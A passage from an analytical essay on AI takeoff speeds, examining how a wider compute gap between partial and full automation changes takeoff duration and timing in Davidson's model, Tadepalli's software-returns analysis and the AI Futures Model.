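Davidson calculates that, by the time someone trains AGI, the world would have enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies of it. This follows roughly from his other figures, since chips that can perform 10³⁶ FLOP in four months (about 10⁷ seconds) do 10²⁹ FLOP per second, and each copy needs 10¹⁶. If the copies had to do the work of 10 billion people, there would be 1,000 copies for each person, enough runtime compute to replace about 1.5 OOMs of training compute. AI software research employs only tens of thousands of people. With at least 100 million copies for each of them, the limit on how much training compute the copies could replace would matter more than the supply of chips.

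All of this assumes that longer thinking reduces only the training needed for full automation, but it would also help AI reach 20% automation with less training. If it lowered both requirements by 2 OOMs, takeoff would start sooner but the gap would still be 8 OOMs. Longer thinking could even widen the gap, because producing 100 answers is useful only if something can recognise the best one, and the last tasks to be automated may be those where good answers are hard to recognise. Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, asks whether including runtime compute changes the GATE model's results at all.

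Whether the reduction applies also depends on the evidence behind the forecast. Davidson based his 4 OOMs partly on models that answered almost immediately, so it is reasonable to subtract something for longer thinking. But the leading models of 2025 and 2026 already reason at length when they take benchmarks, so an estimate of the gap based on their scores already includes much of the benefit. Subtracting another 1–3 OOMs would count that part twice.

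## How long takeoff lasts with a wider gap

Converting a gap into years requires a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow as AI crosses it. Davidson started with a toy model and ended with thousands of simulations. The resulting estimates for a gap of about 4 OOMs range from 3 to 12 years.

| Calculation | Gap | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 4 OOMs | 8 years |
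| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | 4 OOMs | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, AI helps with research | 4 OOMs | 5 years |
| Random inputs, which favour smaller gaps | 3.3 OOMs | 4 years |
| Random inputs, AI research may also be easier to automate | 3.3 OOMs | 3 years |

The toy model begins at "wake-up", when investors recognise what AI is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* informally describes this as the point when AI looks exciting in rigged demos and investors put in more money. In the Full Takeoff Model, wake-up occurs when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

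After wake-up, the world's spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, then faster. Software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Together these add about 0.4 OOMs of effective compute a year. Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, which adds another 0.3 OOMs a year until that share reaches a limit.

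The Full Takeoff Model includes obstacles that the toy model leaves out, such as the time it takes to build factories for new chips and researchers' tendency to duplicate each other's work. These raise the estimate from 8 years to 12, and accounting for help from AI then lowers it to 5.

In the simulations with random inputs, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. For the online version of the model, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date for full automation of 2045, compared with 2043 in Davidson's summary. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson forecasts a median of 3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

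### A boost that works only once

Using a larger share of the world's chips helps much more with a narrow gap than with a wide one. In Davidson's example, developers can raise the share tenfold during the crossing, which supplies 1 OOM however wide the gap is. Everything else has to come from the slower 0.4 OOMs a year:

takeoff time ≈ gap/0.7, for gaps up to about 2.3 OOMs

takeoff time ≈ (gap − 1)/0.4, for wider gaps

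| Gap | Takeoff time without help from AI | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 years | 0.7 OOMs a year |
| 4 OOMs | 7.5 years | 0.53 OOMs a year |
| 8 OOMs | 17.5 years | 0.46 OOMs a year |

Davidson rounds the results for 2 and 4 OOMs to 2–3 years and 8 years, respectively. Going from 4 to 8 OOMs more than doubles the time, because the larger share contributes no more to crossing the wider gap than the narrower one. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* include a similar pessimistic case, in which crossing 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes 16 years.

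If flatter scaling delays partial automation, developers may also be using as large a share as they can by the time it arrives, leaving no further boost from raising it. Davidson estimated that developers had room to raise the share by 3–4 OOMs in 2023 but would have room for only 1–2 OOMs by 2030. Without the boost, crossing a gap of 8 OOMs would take 20 years at 0.4 OOMs a year.

### How AI speeds up its own progress

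When AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project, moving the researchers to the other half doubles output. Copies of the AI soon outnumber the people they replaced, which raises output further until the human half of the work holds everything up. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited copies would add another factor of four. If AI does a share x of the tasks, then

smallest gain in output = 1/(1 − x)

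largest gain in output = 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% raises it by a factor of 4 to 64. The upper end of each range is roughly the lower end cubed, and the exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's guess about how badly a shortage of work on one task holds back the others.

Equipment also limits the gains. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would speed up hardware research about 100-fold with the same equipment, but would raise world output only about sixfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is compute for experiments.

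The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that AI's contribution to hardware and software progress becomes significant compared with rising human investment when AI has automated roughly 25% of tasks, while the threshold for spending on chips is about 45%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. In the median simulation, the doubling time for software efficiency falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 1.2 years two years before and 0.2 years one year before.

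Help from AI makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. A simple calculation gives the same factor. If AI's share of tasks, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and progress speeds up by the smallest gain, 1/(1 − x), then each OOM takes time proportional to 1 − x, the share of tasks left to people. That share averages 40% over the crossing, so the crossing takes 40% as long as it would without AI.

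By this calculation, 8 OOMs take twice as long as 4 if the curve is equally flat throughout. The result is very different if the extra OOMs all come at one end. The table assumes that effective compute would grow by 0.5 OOMs a year without AI's help.

| Where the extra 4 OOMs fall | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| No extra OOMs | 3.2 years |
| Between 90% and 100% automation | 3.6 years |
| Evenly across the gap | 6.4 years |
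| Between 20% and 30% automation | 9.2 years |

Falling returns therefore add the most years to takeoff when they begin soon after the start point. When returns fall near the end, AI is already doing nearly all the research that produces the extra OOMs, so those OOMs take less time.

The figure for the late OOMs is too optimistic, though, because it implies that AI progresses by 4 OOMs in under five months, barely enough time for one large training run. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* makes a related objection, that progress can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero.

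More research effort also brings diminishing gains in speed. If quadrupling the effort only doubles the speed, AI speeds up the crossing by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.5, and the late OOMs add 1.7 years instead of 0.4. The calculation assumes that AI automates research at the same pace as other work. If the difficult last 10% is mostly medicine and management, AI might be doing all of its own research long before it can automate them.

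Runs of the Full Takeoff Model fall between these extremes. If full automation requires 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap is 7 OOMs, the start point stays at 10³² and takeoff lasts about 8.6 years, compared with 5 years for Davidson's best guess. That result partly reflects how the code lowers the thresholds for easy tasks when the gap widens. With those thresholds held fixed, takeoff lasts about 11 years. If takeoff time grows in proportion to the gap, 8 OOMs would take 10–13 years.

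Even that may be too short, because research in the model gets harder as technology approaches physical limits. Each doubling of total research effort brings fewer doublings in efficiency than the last, and the number falls steadily towards zero. Four extra OOMs at the end could therefore take more research than the first four did.

### Why a wider gap can bring full automation sooner

If the effective compute needed for full automation stays fixed, widening the gap lengthens takeoff but makes full automation arrive sooner. The reviewer of Davidson's report found this counter-intuitive enough to recommend pointing it out wherever it might come up.

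This is because widening the gap from below makes partial automation easier. AI that can do a fifth of the work arrives earlier and has more time to help with the rest. The next table shows how this works when effective compute starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI reaches the start point, and then grows 2.5 times as fast on average.

| Start point | End point | Gap | Years until takeoff starts | Takeoff time | Years until full automation |
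|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ | 10³⁶ | 2 OOMs | 16 | 1.6 years | 17.6 |
| 10³² | 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 12 | 3.2 years | 15.2 |
| 10²⁸ | 10³⁶ | 8 OOMs | 4 | 6.4 years | 10.4 |
| 10³² | 10⁴⁰ | 8 OOMs | 12 | 6.4 years | 18.4 |

The two gaps of 8 OOMs give the same takeoff time, but their dates for full automation are eight years apart. Lowering the start point of Davidson's best guess (10³² to 10³⁶) brings full automation forward by about five years, while raising the end point delays it by about three.

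Flatter scaling implies a gap like the one from 10³² to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and full automation would come even later if returns fall before the gap starts. A gap that starts at 10²⁸ FLOP would instead mean that partial automation takes less compute than Davidson thought.

Davidson estimates that help from partly capable AI brings full automation forward by about six years. He also concludes that reaching 2060 without AGI would probably require both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap. Flatter scaling raises the requirement but also widens the gap, so it delays AGI by less than the higher requirement alone would.

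Flatter scaling would raise both the requirement and the gap, which moves full automation later in Davidson's model. In three scenarios that raise the two together, the date is 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and a gap of 3 OOMs, 2044 with 10³⁶ FLOP and 4 OOMs, and 2050 with 10³⁹ FLOP and 6 OOMs.

### Can the gap change by itself?

Critics accept that a wider gap brings full automation forward in the model, but they question whether it would do so in the real world. The result holds only if every other input stays the same, and whatever widens the gap may also change those inputs.

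For instance, the gap might be wide because firms and laboratories find it hard to combine AI's work with people's. AI that could do half of the research tasks would then speed up research by less than it does in the Full Takeoff Model. Customers might also refuse to pay for models that need to think for a long time. Changing the model's inputs to reflect these obstacles can produce a slower takeoff and a later date for full automation, even with the end point fixed.

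Davidson states the result only for a fixed training requirement, which partly answers the objection. His simulations also link some inputs, so high training requirements tend to come with wide gaps and slower growth in investment. But the main links he lists don't connect a wide gap with weaker help from AI, which is the connection the critics have in mind. Their objection therefore still applies to any forecast that widens the gap and changes nothing else.

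A similar problem affects Davidson's sensitivity analysis, which moves one input at a time between a cautious and an aggressive value. By his ranking, the inputs that matter most for takeoff time are, in order:

1. the training requirement for AGI
2. the gap
3. how much speed research loses when more people work in parallel
4. how much better software gets with more research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
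6. how badly the tasks AI can't do hold up research
7. how far longer thinking can replace training

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the analysis as superficial. The reviewer objected that the effect of each input depends on the default values of the others, so the ranking could mislead, and wanted Davidson to average over the other inputs and test inputs in pairs.

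Testing inputs in pairs is especially important for flatter scaling, because flatter scaling moves the top two inputs together. Davidson simulated the opposite case by lowering the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, which also favours smaller gaps. This cut the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7 and brought full automation forward from 2043 to 2033.

Davidson also argues that a takeoff lasting decades is implausible unless AGI is extremely hard to develop, because AI worth trillions of dollars a year would attract investment and speed up research. Flatter scaling could make AGI that hard, and so could a shortage of data, even with a modest compute requirement. If AI quickly learned the tasks with plentiful data and then stalled on the rest, disappointed investors might cut their spending, which the model doesn't allow for.

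### Crossing at the speed of recent years

The toy model's average of 0.5 OOMs a year now looks slow. Physical training compute has been growing by about 0.65 OOMs a year, mainly because developers' spending has grown about 2.5-fold each year. Algorithmic progress adds about 0.5 OOMs a year if algorithms become three times as efficient annually, or 1 OOM if they become ten times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute by 1.1–1.7 OOMs a year.

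Physical compute can't keep growing this fast for long. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, data centres planned for 2030 would have enough power for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The top of that range is about 2.8 OOMs above the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok 4's training took, which is a little over four years of growth at the recent rate.

The table assumes that the crossing starts from a run the size of Grok 4's and that physical compute reaches the top of Epoch AI's range. After that, it grows by only 0.2 OOMs a year, close to Davidson's initial rates for more and better chips.

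| Growth rates | 4 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's toy model | 7.5 years | 17.5 years |
| Recent compute growth, software improves threefold a year | 3.5 years | 9.0 years |
| Recent compute growth, software improves tenfold a year | 2.4 years | 5.1 years |

Higher growth rates shorten the takeoff, but the wider gap still takes more than twice as long to cross as the narrower one. If takeoff began only after growth in physical compute had slowed, crossing 8 OOMs would take about 12 years with threefold software progress and about 7 with tenfold.

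The row with tenfold progress fits a flatter curve better, since the same improvement in software replaces more compute when returns are low. But the figures may overstate the growth of physical compute, because Anthropic has kept most of its training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. If other developers did the same, nearly all the growth in effective compute would have to come from software, at 0.5–1 OOM a year, and a gap of eight OOMs would take 8–16 years to cross.

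AI companies already report that their models speed up their own work, as Tadepalli notes, so recent software progress includes some of AI's help with research. Dividing all these times by 2.5 to allow for that help would therefore count some of it twice.

Multiplying software and hardware progress may also underestimate progress across large gaps. The reviewer finds that each OOM of compute spent on a transformer is worth 1.18 OOMs spent on an LSTM, an older architecture. If researchers found an architecture that improved on transformers by as much, 4 OOMs of physical compute would count as 4.7. The extra 0.7 OOMs would help, but it is much less than the 4 OOMs that halving the returns adds.

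### Can software progress sustain itself?

Tadepalli studies whether AI could keep accelerating by improving the software that improves AI, even if a developer's chips and human staff stopped growing. This is a narrower question than Davidson's.

How long takeoff lasts depends on two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of runtime compute. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so the amount of AI labour doesn't grow. If only efficiency improves, AI does much more work on the tasks it can already do, but the other tasks still get done only as fast as people can do them.

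Tadepalli compares each kind of progress with the growth in research staff that accompanied it:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in staff

capability returns = rate at which software shrinks the human-only share ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth in staff]

Here σ measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1, so that each doubling of research effort yields more than the next doubling requires.

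The central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, well above 1. Efficiency returns are 1.07, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year divided by staff growth of 0.86. Both uncertainty ranges extend below 1. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random, acceleration sustains itself in 49% of draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges reflect only the spread of published estimates.

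These returns determine how much a wider gap matters once AI does all the research. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, no research effort goes to waste, and training and runtime efficiency improve together. If r is the lower of the two returns, then

time to cross 8 OOMs ÷ time to cross 4 OOMs = 1 + 10^(4 × (1/r − 1))

| Returns | How much longer 8 OOMs take than 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 7.6 times |
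| 1 | 2 times |
| 1.07 | 1.5 times |
| 1.89 | 1.01 times |

Among the central estimates that Tadepalli collects from other studies of software research, the lowest is 0.83, for computer chess, and the highest is 1.89, for language models. At 1.89, progress accelerates so quickly that the last 4 OOMs take almost no time. At 0.83, each OOM takes longer than the one before, and doubling the gap has a much larger effect than in any of the earlier calculations.

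An acceleration could also stop partway through the gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the chance of self-sustaining software progress after AGI at about 65%, but expects it to last only 2–3 OOMs, partly because experiments need compute. If AI research became fully automated early in takeoff, that much progress would cover most of a 4-OOM gap but only about a third of an 8-OOM one.

Flatter returns to training compute do not directly change Tadepalli's result, since physical compute is fixed. They matter if whatever flattens them also weakens software progress. Halving the software-driven growth in time horizons would halve capability returns to about 1.7. Using the lowest estimate of k instead, which puts more of the work in long tasks, would reduce them to 1.4. Either change alone leaves capability returns above 1, but both together would reduce them to 0.7.

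Efficiency returns have much less room to fall. A drop of 7% in the growth of efficiency would bring them below 1. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. (Three of the four efficiency estimates that Tadepalli combines come from training, where a flatter curve makes the same improvement look larger, so the measured rate could rise without AI doing any more research.)

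None of this gives a time from 20% to 100% automation of all cognitive work, because Tadepalli models only AI research.

### From automated coding to expert-beating AI

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does forecast a takeoff time, but between different milestones. The forecast period starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the project estimates that developers working at full speed would need 1.5 years to get from there to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

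Much of the acceleration in this period comes from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from coding skill, so it doesn't forecast takeoff. It notes that takeoff could be faster than its model suggests if superhuman taste made AI research orders of magnitude more efficient.

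*TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence on taste. It compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments and expressed the results as a multiplier on compute. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts with a multiplier of 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Scores had doubled every three months since December 2025.

Putting that trend into the AI Futures Model raises the chance that better taste alone produces runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The trend probably overstates progress on the hardest research decisions, because the test uses tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers. But Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, and might have done better with a larger budget.

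Flatter scaling would probably delay the Automated Coder, which would move the start of this takeoff without changing its length, but the takeoff would last longer if AI's taste also improved more slowly. Gan's model, which gives a rough idea of the effect, treats progress between the two milestones as a single capability index, with compute doubling every six months and research becoming ten times as fast for the same compute by the end. Halving the capability gained from research at every level extends the takeoff from 18 months to about 27. If compute also doubled only once a year, the takeoff would last 36 months.

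The AI Futures Project is also more conservative now about how much AI will help before coding is fully automated. This was a major reason its December 2025 forecast put full coding automation 3–5 years later than its earlier model had. If partial automation helps less than Davidson assumed, the early part of a wide gap would take longer to cross, and his estimate of 12 years for 4 OOMs without AI's help would become more relevant.

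The 1.5 years and Davidson's 3 years cover different stretches of progress. An AI that could automate all coding could probably do a lot of other work too, which would put the Automated Coder somewhere inside Davidson's gap. But programmers earn only a small part of the world's pay, so AI could in principle reach that milestone before it could do 20% of cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's final milestone lies beyond Davidson's end point, because it requires AI to beat the best experts, while his requires AI only to match a human professional. The 1.5 years therefore probably leave out the early part of Davidson's takeoff, where a flatter curve would add the most time. They probably also include some of the period after his takeoff, when he expects AI to go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year.
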